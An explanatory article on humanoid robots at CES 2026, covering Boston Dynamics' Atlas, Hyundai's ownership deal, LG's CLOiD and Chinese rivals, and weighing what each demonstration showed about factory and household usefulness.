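# Humanoid robots at CES 2026 and the race between Boston Dynamics, Tesla and rivals

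## What is a humanoid robot for, and who was building them before CES 2026?

A humanoid robot has a torso, a head and two arms, and usually walks on two legs. Some makers and market researchers also count robots that roll on wheels, so sales figures from different companies may not be comparable. Laboratories have built humanoids for decades, mostly for research. Companies now want to sell them as workers, first in car plants and warehouses and perhaps, much later, in homes.

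Many of those companies came to Las Vegas in January 2026 for CES, an annual technology trade show. There, Boston Dynamics, an American robot maker controlled by the South Korean carmaker Hyundai, showed its humanoid, Atlas, live in public for the first time. More than 20 Chinese makers also brought robots. Tesla, the American electric-car maker, was developing a rival humanoid called Optimus.

CES, which once stood for Consumer Electronics Show, listed 38 companies under humanoid robotics in its 2026 directory, more than in earlier years, according to the blog post *CES 2026 Lists 38 Companies In The Humanoid Robotics Category* (2026). The other exhibitors probably explain much of this turnout. Nvidia and Qualcomm, which design chips for consumer devices, also sell processors for robots, and both promoted their robot partners at the show. Carmakers have treated CES as a second motor show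 for years, and Hyundai went there to present itself as more than a carmaker. A robot maker could therefore meet its chip supplier, possible customers and the world's technology press in the same week.

### Why give a robot a human shape?

Factory aisles, shelves, stairs, door handles and hand tools are designed for human height, reach and two arms, so a robot of roughly those proportions could, in principle, take over a workstation without the owner rebuilding it. An ordinary industrial robot arm, bolted to the floor behind a fence, repeats one motion very well, and carmakers long ago gave such arms the jobs that suit them. Robert Playter, chief executive of Boston Dynamics at the time of the show, said the remaining work is hard to automate "because the tasks vary so much" (Crowe, 2026, *Boston Dynamics, Google reunite on next-gen Atlas humanoid*).

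The first job Hyundai has in mind for Atlas is parts sequencing, in which a worker sorts car parts into the order the assembly line needs them. The parts differ in size and weight, and the order changes with the cars being built. A special machine for each variation would cost too much, but a general-purpose robot that can learn this job and then another might be affordable. Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker Its Own Workers Went On Strike To Stop* put the price of an Atlas at $130,000 and reported that Hyundai expects the robot to earn that back within two years. Each robot would have to earn at least $65,000 a year, not counting repairs, which seems reachable only if it works at close to a person's pace for most of the working day.

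This argument supports a machine of human size and reach better than it supports legs, because most factory floors are flat, and wheels are cheaper and steadier on them. Boston Dynamics' own business also complicates the case for humanoids, since the company has perhaps the most famous one in the world but earned its 2025 robot revenue from machines that look nothing like people. Crowe reported that it deployed more than 500 robots that year and took in about $130 million, all of it from Spot, a four-legged inspection robot, and Stretch, an arm on a mobile base that unloads trailers. Stretch had unloaded more than 20 million boxes since 2023, by the company's count in Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028*. A defender of humanoids can reply that Stretch does little besides move boxes. The disagreement depends on whether one adaptable robot can switch between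 jobs cheaply enough to beat several specialized ones, which nobody had settled by the time of the show.

The most obvious drawback of the human shape is balance. A two-legged robot generally falls over if its motors stop, unlike a wheeled cart, so it has to keep correcting its posture. Lifting makes this harder. Atlas weighs 198 pounds (90 kg) and can hold 66 pounds (30 kg) steadily, according to specifications that Carscoops took from The Wall Street Journal. That load is a third of the robot's own weight, and holding it in front of the chest shifts the combined center of gravity forward. The robot has to sense the change through its joints, an ability called proprioception, and shift its body to compensate, much as a person does when holding a heavy box.

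A robot's payload is the weight it can lift or carry. The same specifications show that Atlas can lift 110 pounds (50 kg), but only for a moment. Makers tend to advertise the most a robot can lift briefly, but factory jobs that involve carrying depend more on the lower weight it can sustain.

Joints also add to a robot's cost. Engineers count them in degrees of freedom, the independent ways a robot's joints can move. A hinged door has one degree of freedom because it can only swing. A human hand has about 27, and the version of Atlas that Boston Dynamics introduced at CES has 56 in its whole body. Movement at a joint requires an actuator, usually a motor with gears and electronics, like the one that raises a car window. Each actuator adds weight and cost, and is one more part that can break. Boston Dynamics responded by cutting the number of unique parts in the new Atlas and making each limb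 replaceable in under five minutes, Crowe reported.

Hands combine all of these difficulties in a small space. A human hand has thousands of touch receptors, controls its force finely, keeps out water and heals. A robot hand needs small motors or cables, sensors and wiring in about the same volume. It also has to survive knocks against steel for thousands of hours, at a price a factory will pay. A simple two-finger gripper is far tougher, but it can't handle as many kinds of object, and handling variety was the reason for building a humanoid.

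Some makers want to start in homes, which are also built for people. Playter called that the wrong strategy, citing high costs, low capabilities and the lack of safety standards. Boston Dynamics sells to industry, so this view suits its business, but it is hard to dismiss when a robot weighs as much as a large adult and can fall over.

### Who is steering?

The Atlas that walked onto the stage at CES 2026 was teleoperated, meaning that a person controlled it from a distance, as with a camera drone. Atlas can be controlled with a virtual-reality headset or a tablet, and it can also run autonomously, choosing and carrying out its own movements as a robot vacuum cleaner does. An audience often cannot tell which it is watching. A teleoperated demonstration shows that the robot's body works, but it gives little evidence of whether the robot could do a factory shift, because the operator is supplying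 the judgment.

Engineers also record teleoperators' movements and use them to train robots. The industry calls the wider field physical AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through robots or vehicles, such as a car that detects a pedestrian and brakes by itself. The term suits companies such as Nvidia and Hyundai, which have interests in both robots and cars.

### Atlas from 2013 to 2024

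Boston Dynamics unveiled the first Atlas in 2013. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded and oversaw its development because it wanted robots for search and rescue. Boston Dynamics based the design on its earlier humanoid, PETMAN. Sandia National Laboratories developed one hand and iRobot developed the other.

That first Atlas was hydraulic, with pumps pushing fluid under pressure to move the joints. Hydraulics produce a lot of force in a small space, but they are noisy and can leak, and this early machine also trailed a cable. It was built for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a prize competition that ran from 2012 to 2015. Teams first competed in a simulator, in June 2013, and the best of them received Atlas robots to program for the physical trials that December and the finals in June 2015. The reasoning behind the competition was the same as carmakers use now,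 that a robot should be able to work in places built for people. A damaged industrial plant still has doors, ladders and valves, and a rescue robot would need to use them.

For a decade Atlas remained a research machine, known to the public mainly from videos of it running, jumping and doing somersaults. In 2024 Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic model and announced a fully electric one. Electric actuators are cleaner and easier to manufacture in quantity, which matters much more for a product than for a laboratory robot. The 2024 machine was still a prototype. Crowe reported that by the time of the show, Boston Dynamics had used Atlas for a proof of concept in parts sequencing for Hyundai. A proof of concept tests whether a robot can do a task at all, but leaves open whether it can do the task all day at a profit.

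### Who owns Boston Dynamics?

Marc Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992 as a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Google bought it in 2013 and sold it in 2017 to SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor. By then the company had built a series of admired machines but had no commercial product. It began selling Spot in earnest only in June 2020, and within months SoftBank was moving to sell the company.

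On December 11, 2020, Hyundai agreed to buy about 80% of Boston Dynamics in a deal that valued the whole company at $1.1 billion (SoftBank, 2020). The purchase closed in June 2021, and SoftBank kept the other 20% (Boston Dynamics, 2021). At that valuation, an 80% stake was worth $880 million, the price Crowe gave. *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (Nam, 2026) gives the price as about 1 trillion won, or $674 million. The lower dollar figure seems to come from converting a 2020 price at the weaker exchange rate of July 2026.

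SoftBank's stake in Boston Dynamics fell from 20% to 9.65% as Hyundai's side put in more money. SoftBank also held a put option, which let it make Hyundai's side buy its remaining shares if Boston Dynamics had not listed on a US stock market. Herald Corp reported that the option set the terms of sale in advance, and Nam gave its expiry date as July 20, 2026. On July 16, Hyundai Motor Group (2026) confirmed that SoftBank had given notice to use the option and that the group's shareholders were "pursuing" the purchase, subject to approvals. The purchase was therefore not yet complete, although some headlines that week, including the one in Carscoops, said Hyundai already owned the whole company.

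Hyundai did not disclose the price of SoftBank's remaining stake in Boston Dynamics. In June, Reuters' *Hyundai to buy SoftBank's remaining stake in Boston Dynamics for $325 million* attributed the $325 million figure to a South Korean newspaper. Yang and Kim, in *Hyundai Motor Group to own Boston Dynamics in full with SoftBank stake buy*, cited local reports of about 500 billion won, or $335 million. Chung Euisun's investment provides a rough check on these figures. Chung, Hyundai Motor Group's executive chair, personally owns part of Boston Dynamics, and Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor chief to raise Boston Dynamics stake, fueling Nasdaq IPO prospect*, put Chung's additional investment at 120 billion won ($80.5 million). If that buys a quarter of SoftBank's shares, in proportion to Chung's existing holding, the whole stake costs about $322 million.

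"Full ownership" therefore means ownership by Hyundai's affiliates and its chair together. The planned division, as Seol (2026), in *정의선, 보스턴다이나믹스 인수과정서 개인 지분 확대할 듯*, described it for the Korean news site iNews24, was as follows:

| Shareholder | Before the purchase | After the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| HMG Global (an investment company of Hyundai Motor, Kia and Hyundai Mobis) | 56.4% | 62.5% |
| Chung Euisun | 22.6% | 25.0% |
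| Hyundai Glovis (the group's logistics company) | 11.25% | 12.5% |
| SoftBank | 9.65% | 0% |

The sale also provided a rare valuation of a humanoid maker. Shin Yoonchul, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities, told Yang and Kim that it implied all of Boston Dynamics was worth about 5 trillion won (roughly $3.4 billion). That is about three times the 2020 valuation, but securities firms had published estimates of up to 100 trillion won, according to Nam. The sale price is weak evidence of what the company is worth today because an old contract fixed it, though SoftBank's decision to accept it is somewhat better evidence. Hyundai held a call option, a right to buy the same shares at a higher price, which it could have used from July 21. If SoftBank had believed anything close to the top estimates, it could have let its own option lapse and waited for Hyundai to pay more, but it took the lower, certain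 sum. Investors also read the sale as a sign that Boston Dynamics, which was still unprofitable, would not list on the stock market soon. A senior Hyundai executive supported that reading in KSL's *Exclusive-IPO for humanoid robot maker Boston Dynamics unlikely in 2027, executive says* (2026), a story from Reuters.

### The other makers at the end of 2025

Tesla had the most ambitious plans but little to show customers yet. Elon Musk, its chief executive, told investors in October 2025 that the company would reveal a new version of Optimus in February or March 2026 and begin production by the end of that year, Axios reported.

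Two American start-ups had placed robots in other carmakers' plants. BMW had been testing humanoids from Figure AI at its factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, but had not said whether they would join the production line permanently. Mercedes-Benz had bought a stake in Apptronik, a Texas company, and was testing the robots in a couple of its German factories. Agility Robotics, from Oregon, had concentrated on warehouses. Its robot Digit, whose legs bend backwards like a bird's, was moving plastic bins for the logistics company GXO in Georgia.

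Unitree was the best known of China's many humanoid makers. It had made its name with inexpensive four-legged robots before adding humanoids, and it was preparing to go public in 2026. AgiBot, a much younger Shanghai company, had shipped more than 5,100 robots by the time of its US debut at CES, according to a headline in the trade publication The Robot Report. UBTech, a Shenzhen company listed in Hong Kong, was selling its Walker S humanoids mainly to industrial customers, including electric car makers.

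## What did Boston Dynamics show at CES?

Hyundai held its press event in a Las Vegas hotel ballroom on Monday, January 5, 2026, the day before its booth opened. Spot robots opened the event by dancing in unison to a K-pop song. Zachary Jackowski, general manager of Atlas at Boston Dynamics, then introduced Atlas, a life-sized humanoid, which got up from the stage floor. It walked around for several minutes, waving to the audience and turning its head further than a human can. An engineer nearby was steering it, according to WBUR's *Hyundai and Boston Dynamics unveil humanoid robot Atlas at CES* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story.

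The strangest part of Atlas's routine was how it got up. TechRadar's *CES 2026 robots were wild, silly, and sometimes disappointing* (2026) described the robot lying in a position the reporter would have struggled to get out of, then rising by moving its joints in ways no person could. Most of those joints can rotate fully. A person lying down usually has to sit up or roll over first, but Atlas can fold its legs in whichever direction brings its feet under it.

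At the end, the robot swung its arms toward a second Atlas, which was blue and had been hidden behind a curtain. Boston Dynamics presented this one, a static model, as the version it would sell. The robot that had walked was the electric prototype from 2024.

The prototype and the product differ in more than color. The Decoder reported the prototype's height and weight, Hyundai Motor Group (2026) reported its lifting strength, and the product's figures come from Boston Dynamics.

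| | Prototype | Product version |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2024 | January 2026 |
| Height | 1.75 m | 1.9 m |
| Weight | 90 kg | 90 kg |
| Lift | More than 32 kg | 50 kg briefly, 30 kg sustained |
| Role at CES | Walked on stage under remote control and sorted parts at the booth | Static model on stage, on display at the booth |

"Product version" also suggests a more finished machine than Boston Dynamics had. Its press release, Boston Dynamics (2026), announced that production would start immediately at the company's Boston headquarters, with the first robots going to Hyundai and to Google DeepMind, its new AI partner. But the standard company description at the end of the release still listed Atlas as "currently in development". In a later Boston Dynamics webinar, James Kuzio, who leads the team responsible for the robot's computer and sensors, said the head was on its fifth version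 and would certainly go through a sixth and a seventh before the product shipped.

### Atlas at Hyundai's booth

From January 6 to 9, the Atlas prototype sorted car parts at Hyundai's booth in the Las Vegas Convention Center, repeating a parts sequencing task that Boston Dynamics had tried out at Hyundai's plant in Georgia in October 2025. It picked up strips of roof molding one at a time and placed each in its own slot on a multi-level rack.

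No one was steering Atlas during this task. The Investor (2026) reported that it ran on an "autonomous AI policy". A policy is the software that turns what a robot senses into movements. Engineers stood nearby in teleoperation gear, ready to take over if Atlas made a mistake, and fed any corrections back into its training. Aya Durbin, who heads strategy for humanoid applications at Boston Dynamics, called it "a live experiment".

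That seems a fair description. Hyundai Motor Group (2026) described "fully autonomous actions", which is accurate only for the periods when nobody intervened. Hyundai's accounts of the booth don't include how long those periods lasted or how many moldings Atlas placed in an hour, both of which a plant manager would want to know.

Boston Dynamics' engineers had trained the policy over several days, using newly collected data, although the prototype had already done parts sequencing in Georgia. In announcing its robotics strategy on the Monday, Hyundai Motor Group (2026) had promised that most tasks could be taught in under a day. That promise concerned the product, whose software may well learn faster than the prototype's. But the booth demonstration did not support it, and if anything it suggested that specialists still needed several days to move a familiar task to a new place.

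Crowe reported that Boston Dynamics ran autonomous and teleoperated demonstrations at the booth. Hyundai also built a small stage there for hourly talks about how its robots work, with live demonstrations. The sequencing was autonomous, but any waving and posing was probably teleoperated, as it had been in the ballroom.

### What do the specifications mean for factory work?

Boston Dynamics' sales sheet, *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026), gives the most detailed figures for the product. These are the company's own claims, and the robot did not move at the show.

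Atlas can sustain a 30 kg load, which many workplaces would assign to two people or a hoist. It can lift 20 kg with one hand, and its 50 kg maximum would cover an occasional awkward part. Holding a part twice as far from the shoulder puts twice the turning force on the shoulder motor. The spec sheet doesn't give a distance for its lifting figures, so a customer with deep shelves would have to test how much Atlas can lift at that reach.

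Boston Dynamics says Atlas has a reach of 2.3 m but doesn't define the term. It probably means height above the floor. If so, Atlas can reach about the same shelves as a tall worker, and a factory could keep its existing racks.

**Movement.** Many of Atlas's 56 degrees of freedom are probably small joints in the hands. In the webinar, Chris Thorne, who leads the Atlas hardware team, mentioned ten of one actuator and about 13 of another, which together make up less than half of the total. For factory work, the joints' range may be more useful than their number. In *How Human Should Your Humanoid Be?*, the roboticist Chris Paxton pointed to a video from CES in which the prototype reversed itself partway through a task. In a narrow workstation, a person holding a part has to shuffle around to face the other way, but Atlas can turn its upper body and carry on, so it needs less floor space.

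**Battery life.** Atlas runs for about four hours in typical use but only two with heavy lifting, which is the work Hyundai wants it for. When its charge runs low, it walks to a station and changes its own batteries in about three minutes. A robot lifting heavy parts around the clock would do this 12 times a day and lose about 36 minutes, plus walking time. Recharging takes an hour and a half, less than the two hours the other set lasts, so one spare set per robot should be enough. On these figures, battery changes take up little working time, provided they work every time. If one fails, a person has to come and help, even in the middle of the night.

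Atlas can work from -20 to 40 °C, and Hyundai says it keeps its full strength across that range. Most assembly halls stay well within those limits, but an unheated loading dock in winter or a hot plant in a Georgia summer might approach them. Staff can hose the robot down, and its IP67 rating means that dust cannot get in and that it survives brief immersion in shallow water.

Atlas has three control modes. It does its regular work autonomously, but a worker can also use a tablet to walk it to another part of the building. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset can guide its arms and hands to resolve a problem or teach it a new skill. Atlas receives its daily tasks through Orbit, Boston Dynamics' fleet software, which connects to the systems that factories and warehouses already use to assign work.

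The sheet also lists "fenceless guarding", which means Atlas can work without the cage that surrounds an ordinary industrial arm. Mario Bollini, who led the Atlas product team, said in another Boston Dynamics webinar that if someone comes within two meters, the robot turns its head toward them, blinks its light and will probably pause. Within one meter, it starts to make itself safe, perhaps by putting down its load or slowly lowering its body.

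These distances limit where Atlas can be useful. It would stop constantly on an assembly line where people stand a meter apart, and even in a parts area each passer-by could delay it by a few seconds. Bollini called the boundary deliberately conservative and expects to relax it over time. For now, "working beside people" means working near them in a spot where they don't often walk past, which is one reason parts sequencing is a sensible first job.

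### How did Boston Dynamics redesign Atlas for production?

Boston Dynamics' main decision was to use the same few types of actuator throughout the robot's body. A research robot can have a custom motor in every joint because its builders make only a few robots and repair them themselves, but a manufacturer that wants to build thousands needs far fewer kinds of part.

Thorne said the company's actuators perform two to five times better, depending on the measure, than any it could buy. They are strong for their size, so the one that drives the hip is also small enough for the ankle. Older robots needed a different unit in each place. The webinar's speakers and Paxton said there are two types of actuator, while Hyundai says there are three. Hyundai may be including a smaller motor for the hands.

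Using the same part repeatedly helps in several ways:

- Faults show up sooner. Engineers find weaknesses in a motor by building and running many of them, and each Atlas contains at least ten of each main type.
- Repairs need fewer spares. The left and right legs are the same part, and so are the arms. A factory can keep one arm and one leg in its storeroom, fit whichever is needed, and mend the damaged limb later by changing a motor.
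- Suppliers get larger orders. Hyundai plans a factory for 30,000 robots a year. If they were all Atlases, it would need roughly 690,000 of the main actuators annually.

Companies that supply carmakers routinely handle orders of that size, which is why Jackowski stressed that every component suits automotive supply chains. These suppliers already make motors, gears and castings in huge numbers to strict tolerances, and they are much less interested in making a few dozen units of something unusual. Hyundai Mobis, the group's parts maker, will supply the actuators.

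Heat was a harder problem, because powerful motors packed into a small space get hot, and fans are noisy and can fail. Boston Dynamics put metal cooling fins on the outside of the limbs and kept only one fan, in the head. But hot fins near moving joints could burn or trap a hand, so the designers wanted gaps of at least an inch wherever the robot might pinch someone. They created those gaps at the knees and elbows by setting the lower part of each limb to one side of the upper part. This made the robot wider and gave it the bowed legs that many people noticed at the show.

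The team also put Atlas's batteries on the outside, where the robot can reach them. They had considered an internal battery with fast charging, but a whole fleet charging that way would draw too much power. Hyundai eventually wants to use Atlas in general assembly, where the line rarely stops.

Sharing parts has drawbacks. The same actuator appears several times between the foot and the shoulder, so a small increase in its size adds several times as much to the robot's height. A flaw in its design would also affect every limb of every robot. Boston Dynamics is betting that it can find such flaws while it still has few robots to fix.

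Alberto Rodriguez, the company's director of robot behavior for Atlas, told Koetsier in *Boston Dynamics* that the result was almost an order of magnitude less complex than the previous generation. He did not give a parts count, so this is hard to check, but the shared limbs and motors make a large reduction plausible. It is less clear how much money this saves. Boston Dynamics announced no price at CES. TechRadar's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid robot is now a product* (2026) guessed that Atlas would cost at least twice as much as a $75,000 Spot, and Carscoops later reported a somewhat lower price of $130,000.

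### What does a piloted walk prove?

The stage walk most clearly demonstrated Atlas's balance. The robot stood up from the floor and bent over without stumbling. The engineer presumably chose where it went and when it waved, but software on the robot almost certainly kept it upright, since nobody could correct a two-legged machine's balance by hand many times a second.

Rodriguez told Koetsier that balance and walking used to be difficult but no longer are, and that the main bottleneck is now AI and control. By that account, Hyundai's stage demonstration showed the part of the problem that Boston Dynamics had largely solved. The stage was also flat, and Atlas carried nothing.

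The show is weaker evidence of reliability because it was short. A robot that falls once an hour on average would still get through a five-minute routine about 92% of the time, but it would fall about eight times in an eight-hour shift. Nothing suggests that Atlas was this unreliable at CES, but a few minutes on stage could not rule it out. Kuzio said that "in the lab, robots fall all the time". The team expects the head to survive some of these falls, including a drop from two meters onto the edge of a table.

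The live demonstration suggests that Boston Dynamics had some confidence in Atlas. Leading robot makers rarely demonstrate humanoids in public, WBUR reported, partly because mistakes attract so much attention. In November 2025, one of Russia's first humanoids fell on its face. Start-ups usually prefer social media videos, where they can show only the best attempt, and Boston Dynamics had done the same with Atlas for more than a decade. A failure in front of reporters would have left an embarrassing clip circulating for years, so rehearsals had presumably gone well. The company also reduced the risk by choosing a simple routine and keeping a person in control.

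The walk showed almost nothing about Atlas's perception, because the engineer could see the room and decide where the robot should go. It also didn't test dexterity, since Atlas picked nothing up, or the ability to work unsupervised, which is the main thing a factory would be paying for. The machine that Hyundai intends to buy was a different one, which stood still. CNET gave Atlas a Best of CES award that week, which Hyundai says recognized the robot's readiness for real factories. The award must therefore have rested on the booth demonstrations and the company's plans.

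In an earlier Boston Dynamics video, Atlas moves engine covers between containers and a wheeled rack, given only a list of bin locations. The company says nobody prescribed or teleoperated any of the movements, and that the robot could detect a failed insertion and react to it. This is much better evidence of useful ability than waving from a stage, but the company chose which footage to release, so viewers can't tell how many attempts went wrong.

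The booth demonstration partly avoided both problems, because Atlas did the sequencing autonomously in front of visitors. I would give it more weight than anything else Atlas did at CES, even though engineers stood by and had prepared the task for days.

 

Playter seemed to agree about where the difficulty lies. Scientific American's *At CES 2026, AI Leaves the Screen and Enters the Real World* (2026) quotes Playter telling a CES panel that Boston Dynamics had been making "YouTube-video parkour" ten years earlier, and that "the hard stuff is useful work." Playter also complained to Crowe that most rivals were giving demonstrations or selling robots as platforms, hoping someone else would find a use for them. Boston Dynamics can answer that complaint better than most because it has a specific first job for its robot and an owner that wants the job done, but at CES it too was mainly giving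 demonstrations.

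## What could the other humanoids at the show do?

Atlas was the best known of many humanoids at the show. Science and Technology Daily's *Chinese Innovation Shines at CES 2026* (2026), citing official CES figures, reported that 21 of the 38 companies listed under humanoid robotics were Chinese. A preliminary list in December had 34 companies, including 20 from China and five each from the United States and South Korea, according to RoboHorizon's *China's Humanoid Robot Army to Descend on CES 2026* (2025).

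Chinese companies were a majority only among the humanoid exhibitors. Across robotics as a whole, the trade site CNMRA reported 598 exhibitors, of which 149, about a quarter, were Chinese. It also said that more companies may have brought humanoids than the official count shows. Xinhua Silk Road (2026) reported nearly 30 Chinese companies, but that figure is for "embodied AI" companies, including some that make components. None of these totals separates companies with working robots from those with static models, so eyewitness reports are a better guide to what the machines could do.

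### How well did LG's CLOiD do housework?

LG, the South Korean appliance maker, brought a home robot called CLOiD and promised a "zero labor home". CLOiD has a humanoid upper body, with two arms and a screen for a face, on a wheeled base that navigates with technology from LG's robot vacuums. LG Electronics (2026) said it chose wheels for stability, safety and cost, and that the low center of gravity makes the robot less likely to tip over if a child or pet bumps into it. The torso tilts to lower the arms, but only to about knee height, so CLOiD apparently can't pick things up off the floor.

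Each arm has seven degrees of freedom. Six are enough, in principle, to place a hand anywhere within reach at any angle. The seventh lets the robot move its elbow out of the way without moving its hand, which helps when it reaches into a washing machine. Each hand has five fingers that move independently.

CLOiD uses two kinds of AI model. A vision-language model describes the camera images in words. A vision-language-action model turns images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. LG trained them on tens of thousands of hours of household task data. Even 20,000 hours would be about ten years of full-time housework for one person.

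At LG's press conference on January 5, CLOiD took a towel from an executive's hand and put it in a washing machine. This took about 30 seconds by Roth's estimate in *LG’s CLOiD robot can load the washer for you, slowly*, and a little over 30 seconds according to S&P Global's *Hands are hard, but robots give physical AI high five at CES* (2026). The robot did not drop the towel, which Tom's Guide's *LG CLOiD robot just stole the show at CES 2026* called a positive sign.

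The next day, CLOiD put a shirt in a dryer and a croissant in an oven, both "very gingerly", according to TechCrunch's *I watched LG’s new home robot CLOid do laundry*. When a presenter asked for breakfast, it rolled to the refrigerator, waited for the door to open by itself, and stopped in front of the shelves. Engadget's *LG's CLOiD robot can fold laundry and serve food… very slowly* described a carefully choreographed 15-minute presentation in which CLOiD did take out a carton of milk.

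LG made the door automatic deliberately. In *LG전자 "로봇, 다음 먹거리로 고민"…'원 LG'로 클로이드 키운다*, Kwon (2026) reported that Jeon Hye-jeong, an AI researcher at the company, later asked why the robot should do all the work when the appliances could help. Having the appliances help is a sensible way around a hard problem, and it suits a company that sells refrigerators. But the demonstration did not test whether CLOiD could open an ordinary refrigerator, which is what most homes have.

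CLOiD did worst at folding laundry. Spoonauer's *I saw the LG CLOiD robot fold laundry at CES 2026* describes the robot spreading a towel on a table, trying to fold it in half and then in thirds, and putting it down in a crumpled heap. An LG representative straightened the towel and moved it closer to the robot. The next towel took a minute and came out crooked. Halfway through another, CLOiD lowered its hands to its sides and stopped.

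Spoonauer guessed that the robot was confused or low on power. It may also have been overheating, since Jeon said that folding towels repeatedly at CES had taught LG how much heat management matters. CLOiD did better on a tour before the show opened. Asia Business Daily's *AI Home Robot 'LG CLOiD' Demonstrates Housework at Pre-Booth Tour* describes it folding a towel neatly in half and then twice more, with a slightly untidy result, and loading a basket of laundry piece by piece without dropping any.

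The need for help seems a more serious problem than the speed, which most reporters complained about. At a minute each, 20 towels would take 20 minutes, and an owner might not care. A dishwasher is also slower than a person, but people buy one because they can walk away while it runs, which nobody could have done with the CLOiD that Spoonauer saw.

It is unclear how much of this CLOiD did by itself. LG's description of its AI models implies that the robot chose its own movements, but LG did not say in its release whether anyone was steering it at the show. The choreography would have made autonomy easier, since each appliance and object could start in a known place.

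### AgiBot, Unitree and other makers

*New frontiers in robotics at CES 2026* (Hickson, 2026) gives the fullest account of the other robots. Hickson, a research associate at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, walked the show floor and talked to the teams. The table combines Hickson's observations with press reports.

| Robot and maker | What it did | Speed and reliability | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
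| Unitree humanoids (China) | Boxing, dancing, acrobatics | Fast; the show ran non-stop | Largely by remote control |
| AgiBot humanoids (China) | Dancing | Unknown | Unknown |
| GR-3, Fourier (China) | Played tic-tac-toe with visitors | Never lost a game; speed unknown | Unknown |
| H1, SwitchBot | Tidying, loading a washing machine | Slower than a person; reliability unknown | Unknown |
| HMND 01, Humanoid (UK) | Moved metal rings between bins | Smooth; speed unknown | Unknown |
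| Galbot (China) | Stacked crates, served in a mock convenience store | Unknown | Vision-language-action model; human help unknown |

**Unitree** drew crowds with its boxing matches. Its team told Hickson that the robots had learned their moves by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many movements in a simulator and keeps those that score well. The engineers also added instabilities to the simulation so that the software would learn to recover from disturbances on a real stage. As with Atlas in the ballroom, the software presumably handled the balance. This is progress in balance, but Hickson saw little practical use for it yet.

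Unitree's robots are also small and cheap. The G1, which the company showed at CES, is just over 4 feet tall, weighs just under 80 pounds and runs for two hours on a charge, according to BGR's *China's Humanoid Robots Are Coming For The US Market*. It costs $13,500. Hickson said the boxing robots start at about $6,000, which is probably the price of a different model. A light robot does less damage when it falls, and a company can afford to break a few cheap ones while practicing backflips. But robots this small can't do much of the lifting that Hyundai wants Atlas to do.

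**AgiBot** made its US debut at the show and made the boldest claims. In its announcement, AGIBOT (2026) described most of the industry as "still in prototype or pilot phases" and its own robots as "already deployed at scale in real-world operations". Its three humanoids included the X2, which is about the size of Unitree's G1, and the G2, which stands nearly 6 feet tall and weighs more than 400 pounds, twice as much as Atlas.

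The robots' demonstrations at the show were less impressive than that. A photograph in Semafor's *Chinese robots on display at CES* (2026) shows one dancing to music. S&P Global compared AgiBot's demonstration at Nvidia's booth to one by Allex, a WIRobotics robot that gives visitors high fives and makes a heart shape with its hands. Counterpoint Research's *CES 2026 Robotics Announcements Recap* (2026) called AgiBot's lineup "production-ready", but it surveys 161 announcements and did not involve testing the robots. The case for AgiBot therefore depends on its deliveries, because its CES appearance added little evidence.

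**Fourier**, another Shanghai company, designed GR-3 for care homes and hospitals, with soft skin and expressive eyes. Hickson played tic-tac-toe against it and drew. Tic-tac-toe is easy for a computer, so the game mainly tested whether the robot could see the board and use its hands close to a stranger, which it seems to have done. GR-3 costs $100,000, and its main customers are still research laboratories.

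Robots on wheels did the most useful-looking work. HMND 01, made by a British company called Humanoid, moved metal rings from one bin to another at the stand of Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and other machine parts. Galbot's robot stacked crates in a mock warehouse. Galbot's developers told Hickson that they had to tune their AI models separately for each type of robot, which slows them down because each type needs its own data. SwitchBot, which sells smart-home gadgets, aimed to sell its H1 for about $10,000 but had no firm release date.

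At least one maker, the Chinese company Booster, was selling robots at the show. Its child-sized humanoids cost $10,000 each, and many of those displayed in a mock classroom wore red "SOLD" signs. They are for teaching robotics, so their buyers don't need them to do any work. Most of the teams that S&P Global interviewed expected their robots to go into research or pilot programs over the next few years, and few would discuss dates or prices.

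### Did Tesla show Optimus in Las Vegas?

Tesla's Optimus was probably not at the show. Neither Hickson's tour nor Counterpoint Research's list of announcements places it there, although Counterpoint mentioned Tesla's production plans. BGR compared Tesla with the exhibitors at length and noted that Optimus was not yet on sale and had botched a demonstration in December 2025, but described no appearance at CES. This evidence is indirect, and Hickson could not visit every booth. But Optimus is one of the most famous robots in the world, and reporters would be unlikely to have overlooked it.

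Bloomberg's *China's Humanoids Were Everywhere at America's Top Tech Show* (2026) described the Chinese robots playing table tennis, sweeping floors and practicing kung fu as one of Musk's worries on full display. Visitors apparently could not see Tesla's Optimus at CES, so they had no live demonstration of it to compare with those of the other robots, which included flaws.

### Which tasks worked?

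Robots at the show were good at moving their own bodies. They walked, danced and boxed well, and Unitree's did so for hours at a time. Engineers know the weight and shape of every part of the robot, so a simulator can predict its movements closely. A show floor is also flat, and the routine is the same each time.

The robots could also pick up rigid objects and put them elsewhere, at least when the objects and their destinations stayed the same. A metal ring or a crate keeps its shape wherever the robot grips it, so a grasp that worked once will probably work again. Hickson found the industrial robots the most convincing, especially for moving materials around factories. It is unclear how much of this picking the robots did unaided. Even Atlas may have had more help than Hyundai suggested, since its team told Hickson that people teleoperated much of the system during the show.

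Cloth was much harder because a towel changes shape depending on where and how firmly the robot holds it, so the robot has to look again after every grasp before it can continue. Lee Yoon-haeng, who runs the touch-sensor company Aidin Robotics, told the same seminar as Jeon that folding laundry looks easier than running but is harder for a robot. CLOiD could usually drop a towel into a machine, where the final shape didn't matter, but it struggled to fold one.

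There is less evidence on how well the robots handled small objects. Robots at the show dealt cards and poured coffee, but Semafor reported that they were painfully slow at such tasks at times. Fourier's robot handled its game without obvious trouble. The show hardly tested whether robots could cope with changing scenes, because exhibitors arranged their booths to suit their robots. Jeon said homes are difficult because of things like a child or a pet suddenly running past, and nobody reported a demonstration that included one.

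### What has become of CLOiD?

LG has since moved CLOiD from handling towels to handling rigid parts. At CES, its chief executive, Lyu Jae-cheol, said the robot would leave the laboratory around 2027. Kim (2026) reports in *LG전자 클로이드, 집보다 공장 먼저 간다* that by June LG had decided to put it in factories before homes, where it would face higher expectations and more regulation. The company was also converting four floors of a research campus in Seoul into a "data factory", where people operate robots to record training data.

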